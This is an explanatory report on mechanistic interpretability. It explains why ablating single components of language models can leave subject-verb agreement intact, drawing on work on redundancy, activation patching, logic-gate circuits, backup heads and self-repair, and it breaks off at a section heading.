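# Redundancy in language models: why removing one component can leave subject-verb agreement intact

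## What is a circuit for subject-verb agreement, and what does ablation test?

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb takes the singular or plural form that matches its subject, as in "the key is on the table" but "the keys are on the table". Language models, the neural networks that predict the next word of a text and on which chatbots run, mostly follow this rule, although nobody programs it into them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how, by tracing a network's behaviour to particular parts of its internal computation. Agreement suits this field well because the rule is simple to state and the right answer is rarely in dispute, yet simple word statistics fail on the hard cases.

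The usual way to find the components responsible for a behaviour is to disable them in turn and see whether the behaviour survives. Sometimes it survives every removal. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, searched GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019, and found no particular set of neurons whose removal substantially damaged agreement. They suggested that several parts of the model might each compute the subject's number, so that losing any one of them changes little. This would be redundancy, which means that a model has several components for a behaviour and needs fewer than all of them to produce it. Other explanations fit the same finding, and weighing them requires knowing exactly what a removal experiment measures.

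### The distractor noun

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "keys", but the noun next to the verb is "cabinet". A noun that comes between the subject and verb is a distractor. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) call it an attractor if its number is the opposite of the subject's. They collected about 1.35 million sentence openings from Wikipedia, each cut off just before a present-tense verb, and trained networks on some of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

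Most of the openings were easy. A network that received only the nouns, in order, guessed correctly about 95% of the time, because sentences are often short and the subject is often right next to its verb. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, noun-only networks failed in 40% to 46% of cases. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" always fails in those cases, because an attractor differs in number from the subject. High accuracy on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of subjects.

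Linzen and colleagues studied LSTMs, which transformers have since displaced. The LSTM they trained only to predict words did worse than chance on the hard cases. Transformers do better. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) conclude that transformer language models generally give the grammatical verb the higher probability even when a distractor separates it from its subject, though success varies with the nouns, verbs and distractors.

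Experiments on the mechanism mostly use constructed sentences. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, wrote templates that place a distractor in a prepositional phrase (such as "to the cabinet") or a relative clause, and Lepori and colleagues generated their test sentences from these templates. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use minimal pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The two phrases differ in one word, so any difference between the verb predictions must come from that word. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would predict the same verb for both and get one wrong.

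### Three jobs inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as a representation of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Each block takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head can bring information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP block is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

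For "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", and the vector there starts out with no information about "keys". Yao and colleagues infer that a minimal agreement mechanism must register the number of the subject, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form. MLP neurons and attention heads can both contribute to the first and last steps. Only attention heads can perform the second, because no other component moves information between positions.

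The architecture doesn't assign each job to a single component. Two heads can both copy the subject's number to "cabinet", or one head can copy it to an intermediate word such as "to" and another can copy it from there. Because the residual stream is a sum, later blocks receive everything earlier blocks have added, including duplicate information.

A circuit is a proposed set of components responsible for some behaviour, together with the interactions between them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define it as a subgraph of the model, where the nodes are terms in the model's computation, such as heads and neurons, and the edges are the interactions between those terms. Their example is GPT-2 Small completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, 1.1% of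 all the combinations of head and token position in the model.

Researchers choose the size of a circuit's nodes. In this report, a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can intervene on separately, from a single neuron to a whole block. Lepori and colleagues looked for sets of neurons within one block at a time, while Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit from neurons in many layers plus one attention head. Failing to find one kind of circuit does not rule out the other.

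### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with some other value, then running the rest of the model to see what changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement value.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary choice and that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, so zeroing a component can disrupt them even if that component had nothing to do with the task. Zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that circuits found under zero ablation needed more components to keep up good performance.

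Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. As Wang and colleagues explain, this removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. For agreement, averaging over equally many singular and plural subjects removes grammatical number but keeps, for example, the information that the word is a noun. Averaging over plural subjects alone would keep "plural", so a component that carries number would appear to play no role when tested on plural sentences.

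Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from a different input. If that input is the opposite-number sentence, the rest of the model receives the wrong number rather than no information about number. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes another variant, optimal ablation, which substitutes a constant chosen to keep the model's loss as low as possible.

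Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions. Noising copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, to test whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results when either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising one of them has no effect because the other still has the right value, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

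The sentences with "key" and "keys" are both grammatical, so calling one of them "corrupted" is only a convention. Patching an activation from the plural run into the singular run removes the singular information and supplies the plural at once.

### Accuracy, the agreement gap, necessity and sufficiency

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy. Lepori and colleagues count a sentence as correct if the logit of the right verb ("is" or "are") exceeds that of the wrong one. Yao and colleagues are stricter and require the right verb for both sentences in a minimal pair. A model that always answers "is", as Yao and colleagues' model did at the very start of training, would get half of the single sentences right but none of the pairs.

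The choice of verbs can also affect test results. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) found that models score up to 40% better on verbs they already predict as likely in the context, and that the standard test overestimates how systematically models conjugate verbs. Results for "is" and "are" may therefore not carry over to rarer verbs.

Accuracy, however strict, records only whether the correct form wins. The agreement gap records by how much:

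G = log p(correct verb form) − log p(incorrect verb form), averaged over sentences

Yao and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.8% and a gap of 3.48 for Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model with 8 attention heads in each layer. With natural logarithms, a gap of 3.48 means that the correct form is about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. If an ablation cut the gap on some sentence from 3.48 to 1, a 71% reduction, the correct form would still be nearly three times as probable as the incorrect one, so accuracy on that sentence would not change.

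Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an all-or-nothing measure can make a real contributor look unimportant because removing it crosses no threshold, or make one contributor among many look decisive because removing it happens to cross the threshold. They recommend measuring the difference in logits, which equals the difference in log-probabilities. This measure is also useful because contributions to the residual stream translate almost directly into contributions to this difference.

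Two ratios then express what an intervention does. Necessity is the share of the gap lost when a component, or a set of components, undergoes mean ablation:

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

Sufficiency is how far the verb prediction moves towards the other sentence's verb when the component's activation comes from the opposite-number sentence:

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G on the opposite-number sentence)

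The second formula treats the original sentence's verb as correct in every gap, so the gap on the opposite-number sentence is negative. For Pythia-1b on the sentences with a prepositional phrase, it is −3.48. Ablating one circuit that Yao and colleagues propose for this model reduces the original gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives a necessity of (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping the circuit's activations takes the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48. This percentage is the sufficiency, and 50% would mean a tie between the two verbs. A gap of 0.76 still favours the correct verb by about two to one, so counting correct answers could miss much of the loss from ablation.

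High necessity can also be misleading, because an ablation that wrecks the model, so that it spreads its probability evenly over all words, brings the gap to zero too. Lepori and colleagues guard against this by removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons and checking that agreement survives. Their arithmetic experiment shows why one ablation score is not enough. They trained a small transformer to compute a² + b (modulo 113) and searched it for neurons that compute b², which the task does not require. The neurons they found did not separate inputs by b², since a classifier on their output reached 54.9% accuracy, against 50% for chance. Yet ablating them destroyed the model's performance. An ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component's output, not what that output represents.

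### Two meanings of "there is no circuit"

"This model has no circuit for agreement" can mean that the model computes no variable for subject number. According to Lepori and colleagues, the outputs of a circuit that computes subject number should fall into two classes, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects, whatever the noun. A model without such a circuit could still get many sentences right, for instance through separate associations between "keys" and "are", "authors" and "are", and so on. For the model's predictions to differ on a minimal pair, some information about the subject must reach the verb position, but it need not be a general representation of number.

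The same sentence can also mean that the model does compute the subject's number, but that no small subgraph contains the computation. The word "small" is necessary because the whole model is a subgraph of itself and contains every computation it performs. There is no agreed cut-off for what counts as small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a trade-off between a circuit's size and the performance it recovers, in which 80% of the performance from 1% of the components is more impressive than 90% from 10%. Whether a circuit is absent in this sense is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on whether one counts neurons, heads or blocks.

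If a researcher ablates components one at a time and agreement hardly changes, the model may still contain the variable, because two components that each supply the number would produce the same result. For example, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still performed well on their task with names when they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later blocks together. A null result can also come from the measurement, if accuracy was too coarse or the reference average still contained the number. Lepori and colleagues say that their method can give positive evidence for a computation but cannot yet show that a model definitely does not implement one.

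The null result covers only the subgraphs that were removed, so it also doesn't show that the computation is too spread out for any small circuit to hold. Pythia-1b's 128 attention heads alone allow 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples to be removed. A search that goes block by block could miss a compact circuit made of two small sets of neurons in different blocks. If each set could stand in for the other, removing either one alone would leave "the keys to the cabinet are" intact.

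## How can several components make each one dispensable?

A toy example shows how this can happen and what it looks like in an experiment. Suppose a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts the verb with an agreement gap of 3.6, which makes "are" about 37 times as probable as "is". Some components write the subject's number into the residual stream at the position of "cabinet", and later parts of the model turn that signal into a preference for one verb. Components are removed by mean ablation, which leaves a signal that favours neither verb. Components can produce this gap in several ways, three of which are enough to show the problem.

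### Shares, copies and standby

Several components can each contribute a share of the gap. For example, if three blocks each add 1.2, removing one leaves 2.4, removing two leaves 1.2 and removing all three leaves 0. The losses add up, and each block has a necessity of 33% because removing it alone takes away a third of the gap.

Copies work differently. Two components each write the complete signal, with a value of 1 for the subject's actual number, and a later component reads the sum. This reader saturates, meaning that its response stops growing once the input is large enough:

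gap = 3.6 × clip(a + b)

Here a and b are the two signals, and clip cuts off anything above 1 or below −1. With both copies, the sum is 2, which the reader treats as 1. Removing either copy lowers the sum to 1, which doesn't change the result, while removing both leaves a gap of 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same situation with two neurons that feed a third whose activation levels off. Someone who tested the neurons only one at a time would conclude that neither of the two matters.

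In a standby arrangement, a primary component writes the complete signal and a standby component writes only what is missing. With both in place, the primary writes 1 and the standby writes 0. Removing the primary makes the standby write 1, so the gap stays at 3.6. Removing the standby alone changes nothing, and removing both leaves 0.

Copies give the same ablation results. Both copies, the primary and the standby all count as backup components, defined as components whose removal matters little in the intact model and much more once another component is gone. In the intact run, however, both copies are active, while the standby outputs 0. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by removing one component while holding the other at its intact value. If the components are copies, the remaining one still supplies a 1 and the gap stays at 3.6. Removing the primary while the standby is held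 at 0 reduces the gap to 0.

Swapping in a signal from "The key to the cabinet" also distinguishes duplicate copies from a primary with a standby. That signal is −1, so swapping one copy cancels the other and the two verbs tie. Swapping the primary moves the gap to −3.6, provided the standby responds only to whether the primary's signal is at full strength, not to whether it is correct.

| Agreement gap after the intervention | Shares | Copies | Standby |
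|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Remove one component | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Remove two components | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one, hold the rest at intact values | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0 (primary) or 3.6 (standby) |
| Swap in one opposite-number signal | 1.2 | 0 | −3.6 (primary) or 3.6 (standby) |

In real models, compensation is usually partial, which makes the cases in the table harder to tell apart. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components restored about 70% of what an ablation removed. At that rate, removing the primary component would leave a gap of 2.52, which is hard to distinguish from the 2.4 left after removing one share.

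### How accuracy hides a lost share

Accuracy stays at 100% when one share is lost, and even when only one block remains, because a gap of 1.2 still favours "are" by more than three to one. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that every component is dispensable in all three arrangements.

Whether shares count as redundancy therefore depends on the measure. One of the three blocks is enough for the model to choose the right verb, which makes the other two spare, but the model needs all three to produce a gap of 3.6.

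In harder sentences, removing fewer blocks can make the verb wrong. Suppose the singular noun "cabinet" pulls the prediction towards "is" by 1.5, reducing the intact gap to 2.1. Removing any one of the three blocks leaves a gap of 0.9, so the verb is still right, but removing a second lowers the gap to −0.3 and makes the verb wrong. Whichever block the experimenter removes second will look decisive, although all three contribute equally.

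The same sentence shows that removal and swapping can give different results even without redundancy. Removing one block reduces the gap between "are" and "is" from 2.1 to 0.9, so the verb stays "are". Swapping in the block's signal from the singular sentence reduces the gap by 2.4, to −0.3, because the block now contributes 1.2 toward "is" instead of "are". Swapping any one block this way changes the verb, although removing it does not.

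Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the general result for components that add fixed directions to the residual stream, in amounts that depend on the input, with a linear function reading the total. If component i contributes αᵢ(x) on input x and the readout weights it by βᵢ, the two interventions move the readout by different amounts:

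patching from input A into input B: βᵢ × (αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

ablating on input B: −βᵢ × αᵢ(B)

Patching measures the contrast between two inputs, while ablation measures the absolute level on one of them, and the size of one does not limit the size of the other. Khemais constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any one component flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. No self-repair occurs in these examples, although the pattern resembles it. In self-repair, a behaviour partially recovers after an ablation because later components change what they contribute.

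The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, not enough to change which answer scored higher. Replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect. The activations had a median magnitude of 2.53 but a median deviation of only 0.12 between questions, so zeroing changed them much more than replacement did.

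### How a distributed code differs

A distributed code spreads one representation over many units, none of which holds a full copy. Suppose 36 neurons each add 0.1 to the gap on average, but each neuron's contribution varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.3 because the neuron also responds to other things. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, a single neuron favors the correct verb 63% of the time. The sum of the 36 contributions has a mean of 3.6 and favors the correct verb about 98% of the time.

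Removing one neuron shrinks the gap by less than 3%, which could easily be lost in experimental noise, so one-at-a-time ablation would reveal no clear effect here either. Removing 12 shrinks the gap by a third, as much as removing one of the three blocks, and still leaves accuracy at about 95%. The distributed code differs from the other cases because none of its neurons can reliably determine the verb alone. On the original sentence, any one block or copy can do so, as can the standby component once it is active. The gap also starts to shrink when the first neuron is removed, whereas with copies it doesn't shrink until the last one is removed.

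A code distributed across many neurons can still be compact in terms of larger components. If all 36 neurons belong to the same MLP block, ablating that block removes the whole code, and an experimenter who counts blocks would report a single component with a necessity of 100%.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. A gate consists of one receiver component and the components that send it input.

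- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is present.
- In an OR gate, any one sender is enough, and the receiver stops affecting the output only when all senders are gone.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes independently, and losing one reduces the receiver's effect by that sender's contribution.

Components that each supply a share of the signal form an ADDER gate, and components that each supply a full copy form an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with a hypothetical neuron that promotes "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". The neuron fails unless it receives both "Peace" from the current position and "Nobel" from an attention head that copies the previous word.

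Chen and colleagues built working examples with a one-layer transformer whose two attention heads each write 1 into the residual stream. An MLP then applies a function to the sum, x, using ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND gate, which outputs 1 when x is 2 and 0 when x is 1. 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate, which outputs 1 when x is 1 or 2 and 0 when x is 0. ReLU(x) gives an ADDER gate. A small change to the MLP's function therefore determines whether the same two heads are both indispensable, individually dispensable or partly responsible.

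### Corrupting a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

Suppose two heads form an OR gate. Noising starts from the clean run, where x is 2. Damaging either head lowers x to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so noising finds neither head. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, where x is 0. Repairing either head raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both.

For an AND gate, the results are reversed. Damaging either head changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising reveals both. Repairing one head has no effect while the other is still damaged, so denoising reveals neither. With an ADDER gate, any change to either head changes the output, so both noising and denoising reveal each head's effect.

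Chen and colleagues state in their first corollary that noising can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates.

This scheme does not cover the standby arrangement. Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, but the standby component is inactive in the clean run, so copying its activation restores nothing. Noising and denoising of single components therefore both miss it. Mueller recommends a broader test that would detect it, in which a high activation is injected into an inactive component to see whether the behaviour appears.

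Either sentence in a minimal pair can be labelled "clean", and swapping the labels changes the type of gate. Imagine two detectors that fire only for plural subjects and a reader that predicts "are" if either fires. The detectors form an OR gate for "are" if the plural sentence is clean, but an AND gate for "is" if the singular sentence is clean, because "is" requires both detectors to be silent. Copying a detector's activation from the plural run into the singular run is denoising if the plural sentence is clean and noising if the singular one is. An experiment that swaps activations in both directions for every pair therefore runs both tests, but averaging the results can hide that only one direction had an effect.

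The second corollary concerns a circuit's faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and its completeness, which is whether it contains every component that can sustain the behaviour. Chen and colleagues test completeness by deleting the circuit from the model and measuring the damage. They conclude that the smallest set of connections with the best possible faithfulness contains all inputs to AND gates, all inputs to ADDER gates and any one input to each OR gate. The smallest set with the best possible completeness contains all inputs to OR gates, all inputs to ADDER gates and any one input to each AND gate.

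In the toy model, a circuit with only one of the two copies is perfectly faithful because it produces the full gap of 3.6 on its own, but it is badly incomplete, since the model still has a gap of 3.6 after the circuit is deleted. Any search that rewards both faithfulness and small size will select this circuit over one with both copies.

### The OR gate that automated searches missed

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) had already documented the problem in their own algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). ACDC works backwards from the model's output and tests each connection in turn by replacing the value it carries with a corrupted one. If this changes the output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection in the circuit.

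"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on a one-layer transformer with two heads whose MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), an OR gate on the heads' outputs x and y. The correct circuit contains both heads, but ACDC returned only one. Removing the first head left the output unchanged because the other was still there, but removing the second as well would have changed it. Which head ACDC keeps depends only on the order of its search.

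Two other methods also failed. Head Importance Score for Pruning, which ranks heads using gradients, recovered neither input. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and the OR function is flat at x = y = 1, so small changes there have no effect. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components, found one of the two inputs and several unnecessary nodes.

Redundancy can thus produce opposite errors. If a model has two copies of the subject's number, ablating each one separately makes it seem that the model has no circuit for agreement, while a sequential search like ACDC finds a neat circuit that omits half of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues called their test idealised and said that many easy fixes exist, but they thought it more important to explain real language models, where it was less clear which improvements would help.

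### Combining both directions in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues proposed running both noising and denoising and classifying each connection by which search finds it. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. They applied this method to GPT-2 Small on three tasks, including one in which the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name.

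To check the labels on the names task, the researchers removed either one or two connections into the same receiver and measured the change in the model's output, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. For connections labelled AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For those labelled OR, removing one had little effect. For those labelled ADDER, removing a second added substantially to the damage. These results match the definitions, but the labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps far more than the other, ADDER connections end up in the wrong category. The researchers limited this problem by having both searches keep the same number of connections, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that every label is right.

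Chen and colleagues then added denoising to three existing search methods, including ACDC, and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search harmed the model's performance more than deleting one found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds, as expected if noising keeps an arbitrary input from each OR gate. Faithfulness was about the same, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage over existing circuits.

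Earlier work on the names task had assigned functions to particular heads, so the gates could be compared with those functions. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name fed a single head that steers the model away from that name. This suggests that OR gates join backup or interchangeable paths. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output in all three tasks.

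One of those tasks is called "syntactic agreement", but in its example, the model must continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". This tests whether a pronoun matches the subject in number, so it does not show that OR gates support the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone ablated a neural network. On a simple "but for" view, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Ablation tests whether a component caused a model's behavior in this sense.

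Mueller borrows a standard counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa. By the "but for" test, neither throw caused the shattering, which can't be right. This is overdetermination, in which several causes all operate and each is sufficient for the effect. The two copies in the toy model overdetermine the verb in the same way.

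In preemption, one sufficient cause operates and prevents another from doing so. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw is plainly the one that breaks it. Her throw still fails the "but for" test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. The primary and standby components have this structure, and Mueller also classifies the backup heads that researchers have found in real models as preemption.

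According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the active component in preemption but misses its backup. This holds when the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, as in the toy model, removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged, so ablation misses both.

A more refined definition handles one of the two cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses computer scientist Joseph Halpern's version, which extends the "but for" test by holding chosen other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock actually missed. With that fact held fixed, the bottle doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In the table's fourth row, the same test identifies the toy model's primary component as a cause. It doesn't identify a single copy as one, because the other copy's actual value is the full signal,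 and the outcome changes only when both copies are removed.

The "but for" test can thus miss a component that had a role in a behaviour, because the behaviour may be overdetermined and so stay the same when the component is removed. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, also argues this. If the behaviour does change, the test shows that it depends on the component.

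One could object that these puzzles don't apply to networks, because they concern events that either happen or don't, while a network's outputs vary continuously. The objection holds when each block contributes a share, since removing any one block visibly shrinks the gap. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a cut-off to decide which components belong in a circuit, which turns continuous effects back into yes-or-no verdicts. And when the effect saturates, removing one copy can have no effect even on a continuous measure.

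Preemption is also easier to find than overdetermination. Researchers can remove known components and look for others that become active, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does for attention heads. Overdetermination gives them no such starting point, and testing every combination of components is infeasible in a large model.

Researchers do not know how often true overdetermination occurs. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each remains detectable. Chen and colleagues later reported OR connections in GPT-2 Small, which are some evidence of overdetermination but do not rule out preemption.

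Yavuz examined more directly how contributions combine, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted a subset's effect well, although the actual effect was typically only about 80% of that sum.

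Even so, in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was small and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Nearly additive contributions can therefore look interchangeable when the test only measures whether the answer changes, especially if the original margin is small.

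## Do other components take over when one is removed?

Whether trained models contain anything like the toy model's standby component is an empirical question. Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case in GPT-2 Small, in a circuit that handles names. Researchers have since explained it in quite different ways, and some of those explanations involve no takeover.

### Backup heads for names

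In the sentence about Mary and John, the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. Earlier heads steer attention away from the repeated "John", and three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same name but lower its logit.

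To check for redundancy, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now supplied the name, and the researchers called the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". Only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to "John".

The name "backup" fits the eight heads poorly, because it suggests a head that sits idle until another fails. The main contributors after the knockout had already pushed the output slightly towards "Mary" before it. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against "Mary" after the knockout, and one of them began to push towards it. Two of the eight backups, heads 0 and 7 in layer 9 (written 9.0 and 9.7), can't have changed their output. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and heads in the same layer run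 in parallel, so these two receive nothing from the name movers. The knockout could change only how later parts of the model used their output.

Measuring only faithfulness, or how closely a circuit matches the model, would not have revealed the backup heads. The full circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46, while a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads comes within 0.1 of the model's logit difference.

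Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They did not determine how the compensation works.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of it through one of the negative heads, 10.7, which lowers the logit of a token the model is already predicting. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it less. Head 10.7 also normally weakens the prediction before the other negative head, 11.10, acts on it, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more. This restores suppression, and so lowers the logit of the predicted name. The route through 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect, which is the part that passes through other components.

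### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a much larger model, a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

The direct effect of each attention or MLP block is what its own output adds to the measured logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the block is ablated and the rest of the model responds. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later blocks.

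To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one block at a time by replacing its output with its outputs from other prompts, then remeasured the direct effects of all later blocks. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of the attention block in layer 20, while the direct effects of other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

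They measured compensation by summing the changes in the later blocks' direct effects. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this figure.

Part of that 70% came from weaker suppression by late MLP blocks, not from any block taking over. These blocks often suppress the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they suppress it less when an earlier block stops promoting it. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This counts as 70% compensation, although no component has supplied the missing signal. Attention blocks made up a larger part of the response to ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

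DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that they disprove Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but this claim is slightly too strong, because dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2 Small. They suggest instead that training occasionally breaks components even without dropout and so rewards robustness, but they describe this as conjecture.

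### Single heads on ordinary text

Facts and names are narrow tasks, and a whole block is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the data that language models train on. They tested seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, mostly on a million tokens each. They defined self-repair for the token that actually comes next:

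self-repair = change in the token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The models included Pythia-1b, in which Yao and colleagues studied agreement. The recovery was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and identified two factors that contribute to it.

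The final LayerNorm is one reason the remaining components can compensate for a removed head. It divides the model's final vector by a measure of the vector's size before the model turns it into logits. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them.

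Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm contributes around 30% but warn that this is only a rough indication. They also describe the figure as a share of total self-repair in one place and of the head's direct effect in another. For agreement, the exact share matters less than how LayerNorm changes the logits. Dividing by a smaller number scales up the logits of "is" and "are" by about the same factor. This can widen an agreement gap that other components still produce, but it can't replace missing information about the subject.

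The other contributor is a small set of "anti-erasure" neurons. In the intact model, these neurons suppress the token that a head promotes, and they suppress it less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP block, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and much of their effect cancelled out.

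Rushing and Nanda also offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a draft of the final prediction. If one head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed remains in the residual stream, and a later head that can copy the name responds to that signal, which would make it a genuine backup. They caution that ablation puts a model in states that might not arise from any input, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the intervention.

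### Ablation as a dose

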